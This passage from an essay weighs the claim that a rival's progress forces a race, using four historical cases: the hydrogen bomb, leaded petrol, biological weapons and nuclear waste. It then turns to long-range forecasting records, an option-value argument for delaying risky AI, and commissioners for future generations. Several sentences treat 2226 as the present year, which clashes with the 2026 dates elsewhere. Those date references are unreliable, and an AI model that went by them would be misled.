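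The commissioners could not settle the question and passed it to President Harry Truman, as their report in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows. When his three advisers met on 31 January 1950, they discussed the chance that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project who had spied for Moscow, had given the Soviets a head start, according to Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson favoured going ahead. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, opposed it because he thought the country already relied too much on weapons of mass destruction. Truman reportedly asked them whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and decided within minutes. He announced only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the Super, but in March he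 secretly ordered an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

Truman was right about the Soviet Union. Its physicists had been studying fusion weapons for several years, and York concludes that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet fusion device, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The advisory committee had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, but they did so in six years.

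York asked how much worse off the United States would have been if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead regardless. He assumed that Washington would have started its own crash programme after the first Soviet test involving fusion, in August 1953:

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fission bomb of 500 kilotons | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
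| First American hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet test of a comparable bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Americans would have come second by about five months. Producing enough bombs to matter takes several years after a first test, and the United States had more factories. It also had a large stock of atomic bombs and a fission bomb more than 20 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. York therefore calls the widespread belief that restraint would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong".

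Time's article reports the opposite view from two Washington reporters, who held that opposition to the bomb had caused needless delays and that the United States had nearly lost its superiority as a result. The disagreement comes partly from what each side counts as a hydrogen bomb. Time counts the Soviet test of August 1953, which came nine months after the first American one. York points out that this device produced a few hundred kilotons, probably less than the largest American fission bomb, and that the Soviets first tested a design with no upper limit on its power in 1955. York is right on the physics, but few people outside the weapons programmes could have known that in 1953.

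York's most probable alternative is less well supported than his worst case. He expected the Soviets to take longer without an American test to show them that a better design existed and perhaps give them radioactive debris from which to work it out. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later argued that debris from the 1952 test may well have revealed the essential secret, since British scientists learned it by analysing debris from the Soviet test of 1955. Soviet designers denied this and said that their chemists could not yet read the debris in 1952. If they were telling the truth, the Soviets might have kept to their actual schedule even without an American test, but York's worst case already allows for that.

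York thought restraint had its best chance of lowering the long-run risk if neither side found the design until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were both in power. They were more interested in arms control than their predecessors and might have agreed to a ban. He put the odds of this well below even, but thought a ban would have been valuable enough to justify a small military risk. In the comparison between going ahead and waiting, he thought L, the loss from coming second, was so small that even a small Δp would justify waiting, though nobody can check how large Δp was. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer changed his mind after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, largely because he had come to see a Soviet bomb as inevitable.

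The tests did harm people. In March 1954 a 15-megaton American bomb, more powerful than its designers expected, spread fallout over inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so most of the damage the committee feared has not happened, but it has remained a risk for more than 70 years and may still be one in 2226.

### Leaded petrol

Commercial competition drove the spread of leaded petrol. Early car engines "knocked" when the fuel burned too suddenly, which prevented engineers from building more efficient ones. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped the knocking, and the new fuel went on sale in February 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, and DuPont manufactured the additive. In a 1923 letter quoted in *Ethyl* (Kovarik,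 2005), Irénée du Pont told a colleague to treat the project "like a war order", since every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

Then workers who made the additive began to hallucinate and die. By the spring of 1925, counts of the dead ranged from 11 to 15. The company suspended sales, and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming invited industry, labour and medical experts to a one-day conference in Washington in May. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records what they said. The country feared running out of oil at the time, and Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that could make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and perhaps eventually twice as far. Commander E. E. Wilson of the Navy said that it made the only satisfactory fuel for naval aircraft and that keeping the supply was of great military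 importance.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, warned that lead was a slow poison that built up in the body. A factory might protect its workers, she said, but nobody could control the whole country. She cited Britain in 1916 as an example of how to act in a real emergency. The British were desperate for fighter aircraft, but the varnish on the wings was poisoning workers. After about 12 deaths, British chemists found a substitute while the war was still going on. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead from petrol would become by far the greatest industrial poison.

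The two sides disagreed mainly about who had the burden of proof. Howard argued that the company should give up the additive only if someone proved it harmful, not because of "fears". Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, wanted sales to stop until someone proved it safe. Neither side could impose its rule on the other, because no federal law let Cumming ban the product. The conference endorsed the company's voluntary suspension and asked for a committee of seven experts to report by 1 January, little more than seven months later.

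The experts mostly studied garage workers and drivers in Ohio, and in January 1926 they found "at present no good grounds" for a ban if governments regulated the fuel properly. But Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, acknowledged that they had examined few people for a short time. They wrote that longer exposure might lead to recognisable poisoning or to less obvious chronic disease, and they asked for the research to continue. Sales resumed, and Kovarik found that independent research stalled for about 40 years. During that time, most of the evidence came from Robert Kehoe, who was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director.

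The companies' claim that they had no alternative was untrue. Kovarik shows that General Motors had studied alcohol from the start, and that Thomas Midgley, who led the search, acknowledged in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking and that other countries used alcohol widely in motor fuel. Some months after telling the conference that only lead would do, Howard wrote to General Motors that fuel containing benzene prevented knocking as well as leaded petrol or better. Lead cost about one cent per gallon treated. The Ford Motor Company told a member of the committee that producers could reportedly make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon, so a blend with 10% alcohol would have contained one or two cents' worth and used less petrol. Ford competed with General Motors and may have overstated the case for alcohol, and later research established that benzene causes cancer. Still, the figures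 suggest that the public would not have paid much more for safer fuel. General Motors would have lost more, since Midgley had forecast $36 million a year in revenue from lead.

The damage became clear only after several decades. Surveys found that from 1976 to 1980 virtually every young child in the United States had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. American doctors now start to intervene at 3.5. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. The total covers lead from every source, although petrol was the main one for most of the period. There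 were no national blood samples before 1976, so they estimated children's lead levels in those years from petrol sales.

The number of deaths is less certain. Researchers at one institute attributed 850,000 deaths in 2019 to high blood pressure caused by lead, while another team counted other damage to the heart and arteries and arrived at nearly 5.5 million (WYSO, 2023). Both figures are global and include all sources of lead. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths each year. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, the subject of *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*.

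The premises of the necessity claim fail for leaded gasoline. General Motors' rivals were selling fuels without lead, so they would not have done the same harm if the company had held back. Coming second would have hurt the Ethyl Corporation's owners and few others. Delay would also have lowered the risk if somebody had used the time to follow exposed people for years. The children who lost the most were born more than 40 years after the conference, so no study at the time could have included them, but Hamilton and Henderson predicted the harm from what doctors already knew about lead.

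### Biological weapons

In 1969 the United States had a working arsenal of biological weapons. That spring, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons (summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). President Richard Nixon later said there had been no such review for more than 15 years (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind because they assumed the Soviet Union had such weapons too.

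The case for giving up biological weapons was mostly practical. Germs act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the side that releases them, so generals had little use for them on a battlefield. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, added that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which was not in the interest of the strongest country. Nixon also warned that biological weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations".

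On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), he also ordered officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two programmes separately. This let him give up biological weapons while keeping chemical weapons as a deterrent. The offensive biological programme had just become effective after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and the military destroyed the stockpile over the next three years.

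Other countries followed, at least on paper. In April 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and dozens of others signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. It came into force in 1975. The treaty included no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could do little except complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

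The Soviet Union cheated from the beginning, setting up a large network of supposedly civilian laboratories in the early 1970s to hide its biological weapons work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted after the Cold War that the programme had continued throughout, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

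This is the clearest confirmation in the four cases that a rival may go ahead anyway. Soviet leaders, however, may never have believed that the Americans had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence helped to mislead them by using double agents to suggest that secret weapons work continued. The United States held back without making Soviet leaders more confident that it was doing so, and the treaty provided no verification that could have reassured them.

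Yet the United States did not suffer for falling behind in biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its own against the United States, and the nuclear deterrent that Nixon relied on was enough. The renunciation probably lowered the risk from these weapons, but most of it remained. A continuing American programme would have added its own possible accidents and helped other countries learn the methods. However, if a Soviet laboratory had released a contagious agent such as smallpox, the epidemic would still have reached countries that had kept the treaty.

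### Nuclear waste

The nuclear waste problem began during the Second World War, when Americans hurried to produce plutonium at Hanford in Washington State because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They stored the liquid waste in underground tanks as a temporary measure. About 56 million gallons are still there in 177 tanks, some of which have leaked, and the government expects the clean-up to take most of this century and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Used fuel from commercial power stations later added much more waste.

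Congress was also under pressure when it decided where to bury this waste, though not from a rival. Electricity companies were running out of storage space, and the government had promised to begin collecting their spent fuel in January 1998. To save time and money, Congress chose in 1987 to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, over the state's objections.

In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a safety standard for the site and to make it consistent with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's panel reported in 1995 that there was no scientific basis for stopping the analysis at 10,000 years. The highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years in the future, after the containers had failed, and geologists could assess the site for about a million years. The EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years when it issued its rule in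 2001. For that period, the rule limited the dose to anyone living nearby to 15 millirem of radiation a year, about a twentieth of what an average American gets from natural sources. The agency argued that projections became too uncertain after that and that other waste rules used the same period.

Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the 10,000-year limit, holding that Congress had told the EPA to follow the Academy and that the agency had not done so. The ruling favored future generations, but the judges didn't decide how much people in the distant future matter.

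The EPA's 2008 rule keeps the limit of 15 millirem for 10,000 years and sets a limit of 100 millirem from then until a million years from now. It therefore allows people in the year 20,000 nearly seven times the dose it allows people in 2226. The EPA justified the difference by the growing uncertainty of the projections. If the difference is read as a discount rate instead, it comes to about 0.02% a year, a fifth of the pure time preference that Stern used in his climate review. Economic discounting would have made the rule pointless, because even at 0.1% a year, a $1 trillion loss 10,000 years from now counts for only $46 million, and the same loss a million years from now counts for effectively nothing.

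The government applied for a construction licence in 2008 and calculated that the site would meet both limits. Nevada's politicians had fought the project for decades, and local opposition, rather than the million-year rule, stopped Yucca Mountain. The Obama administration abandoned the project, and Congress stopped funding it. In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff concluded that the design met nearly all the safety requirements, apart from rights to land and water that the government did not hold. American power stations still keep about 90,000 tonnes of used fuel on their own sites, and taxpayers have paid the companies billions of dollars in damages for the broken promise.

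Finland started planning at about the same time, and in 1983 its government set a timetable for burial to begin around 2020. The waste company Posiva needed the consent of the host municipality, which had a legal veto. The council of Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, voted 20 to 7 for the repository in 2000, and parliament approved it by 159 to 3 the next year. At Onkalo, engineers have dug tunnels more than 400 metres deep in rock nearly two billion years old. They will seal the fuel in copper canisters and pack these in clay that swells when wet. Finnish regulators limit the radiation dose for several thousand years. After that, they limit how much radioactive material may escape, so they don't have to guess how people will live.

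Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run without real fuel in August 2024. The regulator was due to finish its review by the end of 2023, but the ministry extended the deadline more than once. At the start of 2026, Finland had tunnels and a plant for sealing the canisters, but the safety review was at least two years behind schedule. The delay was not a disaster, because used fuel can stay in pools or steel casks for decades as long as someone looks after it.

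Delay gave researchers time to study doubts about the canisters, such as a claim by Swedish chemists that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen. But waste that stays on the surface depends on every later government having the money and the will to guard it, and burial ends that dependence. Waiting a few years to check the design lowers the long-run risk, but the risk rises if burial is put off indefinitely.

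### How much four cases can prove

The next table shows how well the premises held up. The entry on delay for the hydrogen bomb is the least certain because it depends on what would have happened if fusion weapons had been banned in the 1950s.

| | Would the rival have gone ahead? | Was second place much worse? | Would delay have lowered the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps, if it had led to a ban |
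| Leaded petrol | No, rivals had safer fuels | Only for the owners | Yes, with proper studies |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly (by giving them up) |
| Nuclear waste | No rival | No rival | Yes for a time, then no |

In both weapons cases the rival went ahead, and the United States would not have lost much by holding back. Sceptics of racing often dispute the claim that the rival will go ahead, but on this record the claim that second place would be a disaster is weaker. Two cases are very few, however. If rivals went ahead only half the time, a quarter of such pairs would still show the rival going ahead in both cases.

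The choice of cases matters even more. All four are well known because something went wrong or nearly did, and critics have long used three of them as warnings. Adding the wartime atomic bomb would change the count of how often decision-makers were right about the rival, because Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having a bomb, and the American project continued anyway. A writer who wanted to show that haste helps could choose British radar. In the late 1930s scientists hurried to build a chain of stations that gave warning of German air raids in 1940, and they were right about both the rival and the danger of delay. The writer could also add nuclear power, since countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, and people died from the smoke.

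A fair test would list every technology that governments or companies adopted under a claim of necessity in some period and then score them all. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would be difficult because there are few documents about feared rivals that never existed, and historians disagree about what would have happened otherwise. York's alternatives are unusually careful, but he chose their dates himself.

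The four cases can still refute a general rule. The hydrogen bomb and biological weapons show that "the rival will build it" doesn't imply "we must build it first". Leaded petrol shows that a company can call a product indispensable while its own staff write to each other about substitutes. We can't predict what will happen with AI from these cases, and some resemble AI more than others.

The hydrogen bomb is the closest match for the AI contest between Washington and Beijing. Both involve secret programmes, uncertainty about whether the technology will work, and advisers who disagree about whether a lead would be decisive. The United States could accept coming second because it had another weapon that could serve many of the same purposes. People who fear losing the AI race and those who don't disagree about, among other things, whether nuclear weapons would protect a country against a rival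 with far superior AI. The bomb also had no known civilian use, as the General Advisory Committee pointed out, so holding back would not have deprived patients of a cure. Developing one also required a test that other countries could detect, whereas a company can train and use an AI model in private.

The case of leaded petrol resembles competition between companies. The seller paid for most of the research, the regulator had no power to stop sales, and experts had to give a verdict within months on a harm that took decades to appear. Some harms from AI could also appear slowly, such as the loss of skills or of control over public decisions. The comparison fails for a sudden catastrophe, which would leave no time to gather evidence, like the blood samples used for lead, and then change the law. Lead also differed from AI because doctors had known for centuries that it was a poison.

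Biological weapons resemble AI in that a living agent can spread beyond the control of the people who released it. But Nixon gave up weapons that his generals hardly wanted. No government thinks of AI that way, so his example is weak evidence of whether a state would give up a technology it values highly. The secret Soviet programme is more relevant because it ran for about two decades under a treaty without inspections, in laboratories that looked civilian, as AI data centres do.

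Nuclear waste resembles AI least, because nobody gains by burying it before a rival does. Planners can also calculate how fast plutonium will decay over a million years, since the rate doesn't depend on what people choose to do. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate what their systems will be able to do in ten years.

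## Forecasting records: how far ahead consequences can be seen, and what waiting is worth

Nobody can measure how a technology will affect people two centuries from now, so forecasts that far ahead rely on judgement. Researchers can test judgement by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

### World politics, 25 years ahead

The best test uses forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* once the last came due in 2022. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

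The score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always gives the share of cases in which change occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand.

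| Average error | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Rule using hindsight | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rule of no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Rule using hindsight | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Rule of no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

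The nuclear specialists did well, giving an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else, and after 25 years their lead over the hindsight rule was small. This may be because scientists understand what a country needs to build a bomb much better than what makes a border move.

This is the strongest evidence that anyone can see 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, so the specialists' success consists of identifying three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a fair chance, whereas frontier AI changes fast.

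The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists said 5% within 10 years and 40% within 100, and the others said 13% and 42%. If the yearly risk stays constant, 5% a decade comes to about 40% in a century, which matches the specialists' estimate, but 13% a decade comes to about 75%, far above the others' 42%. The specialists have the better score so far because no one has used a nuclear weapon in combat. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without such use. A 25-year record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and if a weapon had been used, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

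### Why such records are scarce

Muehlhauser (2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*) looked for other records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. He found little to learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and few studies included a simple rule for comparison. The people running even the most prominent exercises he saw had apparently never gone back to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. He commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) to check at least 400 old forecasts, but found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

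The looser records give mixed results. Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now known, describes Richard Albright's 2002 check of 100 technology forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, and fewer than half of the others. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* put the average accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 at 0.76. It also found that 89% named lines of research that had succeeded or were still promising, a generous test because a technology can count as promising without ever succeeding.

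A few people have scored the predictions of writers who looked further ahead. *The track record of futurists seems fine* credits Isaac Asimov with getting about half of his predictions right, often more than 50 years ahead, and Robert Heinlein with about 35%. The programmer Dan Luu examined the records of several futurists in detail, including Ray Kurzweil, who claims 86% accuracy. Luu concluded that their record was "overall quite bad", according to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. Without a benchmark for how difficult the predictions were, neither side can show whether getting half of them right is a good record.

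The longest horizon over which anyone has scored probability forecasts against simple rules is thus 25 years, an eighth of two centuries. Even the informal scores for science-fiction writers cover only about 50 years. A 200-year forecast due today would have been made in 1826, when nobody was recording probabilities for later researchers to check.

### Reaching further back, and further forward

Language models may make it possible to test long-range foresight without waiting for events to happen. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on text from before 1931 and used it to estimate how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the estimates levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise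 after the cutoff in a test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. These tests cover 80 to 110 years, but they don't yet measure foresight. A description can be improbable just because it contains new words, and some later text had slipped into the training data, so the 1930 model contained details of the Second World War.

Other researchers extend a curve forward. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, started from the idea that a noisy forecast should move our beliefs less than a precise one. If V is the variance of our beliefs before we see the forecast, and N the variance of the forecast's error, the weight it deserves is:

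weight = V / (V + N)

In a post, Rethink Priorities estimated how fast forecast error grows from eight trials of aid programmes, such as cash grants and deworming, using forecasts that reached 1 to 20 years ahead. The error grew roughly linearly. If that trend continued, a forecast would keep a tenth of its weight after 561 years according to the post's summary, or 1,600 years according to its introduction. At 200 years, a forecast would keep 24% of its weight on the first figure and a little under half on the second, equivalent to a discount rate of 0.4% to 0.7% a year.

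Uncertainty would then be a weaker reason to ignore people living in 2226 than most of the discount rates economists use. But the calculation extends the line ten times further than the data, and Rethink Priorities found a very wide range of results when it allowed the line to curve. A deworming programme also changes the world much less than frontier AI does.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and experts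 had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Forecasters can't correct for this by assuming that every technology will arrive earlier than forecast, because the same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, although the median forecast was considerably better than a typical individual's.

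Forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The median superforecaster had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert had put it at 3%. We can't yet settle that disagreement by comparing their forecasting records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that skill on precise short-term questions may not carry over to vague long-term ones, and that nobody knows whether to put more trust in AI researchers' knowledge of the field or superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

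### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains the problem with waiting for a technology's effects to appear before responding to them. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol followed this pattern for most of a century.

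Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. Alice Hamilton predicted the harm from leaded gasoline within about two years of its first sale, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although industry had used them for decades. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to keep looking for signs of error, rather than to seek better forecasts. An AI company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

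Competition makes the dilemma worse, because it shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so.

### Are we clueless about the far future?

Some philosophers think the problem is more basic than forecasters' poor records. In 2000 James Lenman pointed out that trivial acts have enormous effects over time. If you hold a door open for a stranger, who then misses a bus and meets a future spouse, you have changed who will be alive in 2226. The couple's descendants may include a tyrant or the inventor of a vaccine. If we should judge acts by all their consequences, we seem to have no idea which acts are right.

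One answer is that the tyrant and the inventor are equally likely whatever you do, so the unknown effects cancel out. Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that this works only for cases like the door, because in other cases we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Pacing AI is one of those other cases, since it might give safety researchers the time they need or might let a more careless developer take the lead.

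Longtermists, who put great weight on the far future, reply that some outcomes last whatever else happens. If each year brings a 5% chance that someone undoes a policy's effect, the effect has about one chance in 28,500 of lasting two centuries. But nobody can undo extinction, so a person who prevents it in 2030 can know that she has made a difference in 2226 without predicting that year's politics. She only has to forecast a few years ahead, which is within the range that researchers have tested.

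*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) challenges this reply by arguing that we may not know whether the long-run future will be good on balance. If our ignorance is deep enough, preventing extinction does less expected good than certain global health charities. Even so, people now alive would still have their own reasons to avoid extinction. A bigger problem is that the reply helps only when we know which action lowers the risk, and the two sides disagree about that for AI.

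### The value of being able to say no

A decision-maker who can't foresee the consequences may still gain by keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but it can't restore a flooded valley. If it expects to learn more in the meantime, leaving the valley alone has an extra value, which economists call option value. An official who compares only the average results of building and not building will omit this value and build too often.

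Suppose a company can build an AI system that has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe system gains 100 and a dangerous one loses 500.

1. If the company builds now, it can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.
2. If it waits a year, the delay costs it 10 of the 100, but tests reveal whether the system is dangerous. It then builds only a safe one and can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81.

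Now let p be the probability that a rival takes the whole prize during that year, leaving the company with nothing. Waiting is worth (1 − p) × 81, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 51%. If the rival's version carries the same danger and the rival doesn't test it, the company also bears a 10% chance of losing 500. Waiting is then better when:

(1 − p) × 81 − p × 50 > 40

That holds while p is below about 31%. A dangerous rival therefore gives the company more reason to hurry, as advocates of racing say, but only if the rival is likely to finish within the year. It isn't enough to show that the rival will build the system eventually.

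The limit also depends on the size of the loss. If a dangerous system would cause a loss of 5,000 instead of 500, building now is worth −410, and the company should wait unless the chance that the equally dangerous rival finishes first exceeds about 85%.

### When waiting reveals little

The example assumes perfect tests. Suppose instead that a year of testing exposes a dangerous system only some of the time and never condemns a safe one:

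| Chance that tests expose the danger | Value of waiting | Limit on p if the rival only takes the prize | Limit on p if its system is equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81 | 51% | 31% |
| 50% | 56 | 29% | 15% |
| 20% | 41 | 2% | 1% |
| 0% | 31 | Never wait | Never wait |

Even without a rival, the delay is worthwhile only if the tests expose the danger at least 18% of the time. The company must also be willing to act on what it learns. The Americans were unwilling to do so when they found that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb.

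Researchers may learn little about a system that nobody has built. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting is strongest when knowledge arrives while the project is paused. If knowledge comes only from working on the project, the company does better to build the system and test it before release, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's late pause.

For AI, some of the numbers in the example are easier to find than others. A company can estimate the cost of a year's delay from its own sales and those of its competitors. It can use a rival's released models and chip purchases to judge how close that rival is, although secret projects and forecasters' poor record on AI progress leave a wide margin of error. It can estimate how good its tests are by planting faults in a model and counting how many its testers find, though real faults may be harder to spot.

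The probability of danger is the hardest number to estimate, because there is no past record of similar systems. With perfect tests, no rival and a loss of 500, waiting is worthwhile if that probability is above about 2%. If we treat both groups' estimates for the whole century as estimates for one system, the AI experts' 3% would justify waiting but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. With a loss of 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Both estimates are above that, so both groups should wait even though they disagree about the probability.

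If the tests do poorly at finding the planted faults, the company should spend money on better tests before it waits a year. If nothing could reveal the danger in time, the choice is between building the system and not building it. Building is still worth 40 if the loss is 500, but −10 if the loss is 1,000. In the second case, the company should not build the system unless it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that a rival will build one that is just as dangerous.

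## Case reports: public institutions created to represent future generations

People who are not yet born cannot vote, sue or lobby, so a few countries have given someone the job of representing them. The Japanese groups of three showed that a spokesperson with no formal power can change minds in a laboratory. A public office has a harder task because it has to persuade ministers who must consider budgets and elections, and who can sometimes change the law that created the office. Israel, Hungary, Wales and Finland have each tried a different design. Germany's constitutional court, though not created for this purpose, has bound a government more tightly than any of them.

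### Israel: a right to more time

In March 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, amended the law on its own proceedings to create a Commissioner for Future Generations. The sponsors, led by Yosef Lapid, argued that politicians tend to solve their voters' current problems and leave the rest to a later government. They cited the Millennium Bug, a date fault that threatened many computers at the end of 1999, which they thought looking ahead sooner might have prevented.

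According to the translation of the law in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, the commissioner's mandate covered 12 fields, from natural resources and health to demography and technology. Defence was not among them, although a Knesset committee could add other fields. The Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill. If he declared that a bill mattered to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of that opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill.

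He could also demand documents from ministries, local councils and state companies. A minister could refuse if releasing them might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety, but still had to hand over any part that was safe to release. The office had its own line in the Knesset's budget, and a Knesset committee decided its staffing.

The right to reasonable time was the strongest of these powers. The commissioner claimed it even when the law required the Knesset to decide by a certain date, which amounted to an informal veto (Krajnyák, *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, 2023). Shlomo Shoham, a judge and former legal adviser to the Knesset, was the only person to hold the post. He later wrote that a commissioner who delayed bills risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he used the power rarely and only behind the scenes (Foundation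 for Democracy and Sustainable Development, *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, 2017).

Shoham bargained in private, so it is hard to credit him with a particular change to a bill. The clearest case is a law that made pensions compulsory. He sat on the committee that prepared it, after poor forecasts had left the pension funds in deficit. He also wanted to stop the government from signing free-trade agreements before it had assessed their long-term effects.

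Shoham's term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the post the next year. Members objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One said that an outsider was "depriving us of our role" by deciding what was morally good instead of supplying facts. The complaint has some merit, since nobody had elected Shoham and the future generations he represented could not correct him. But a commissioner who only supplied facts would have added little to what the Knesset's research service already did.

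### Hungary: an ombudsman who could go to court

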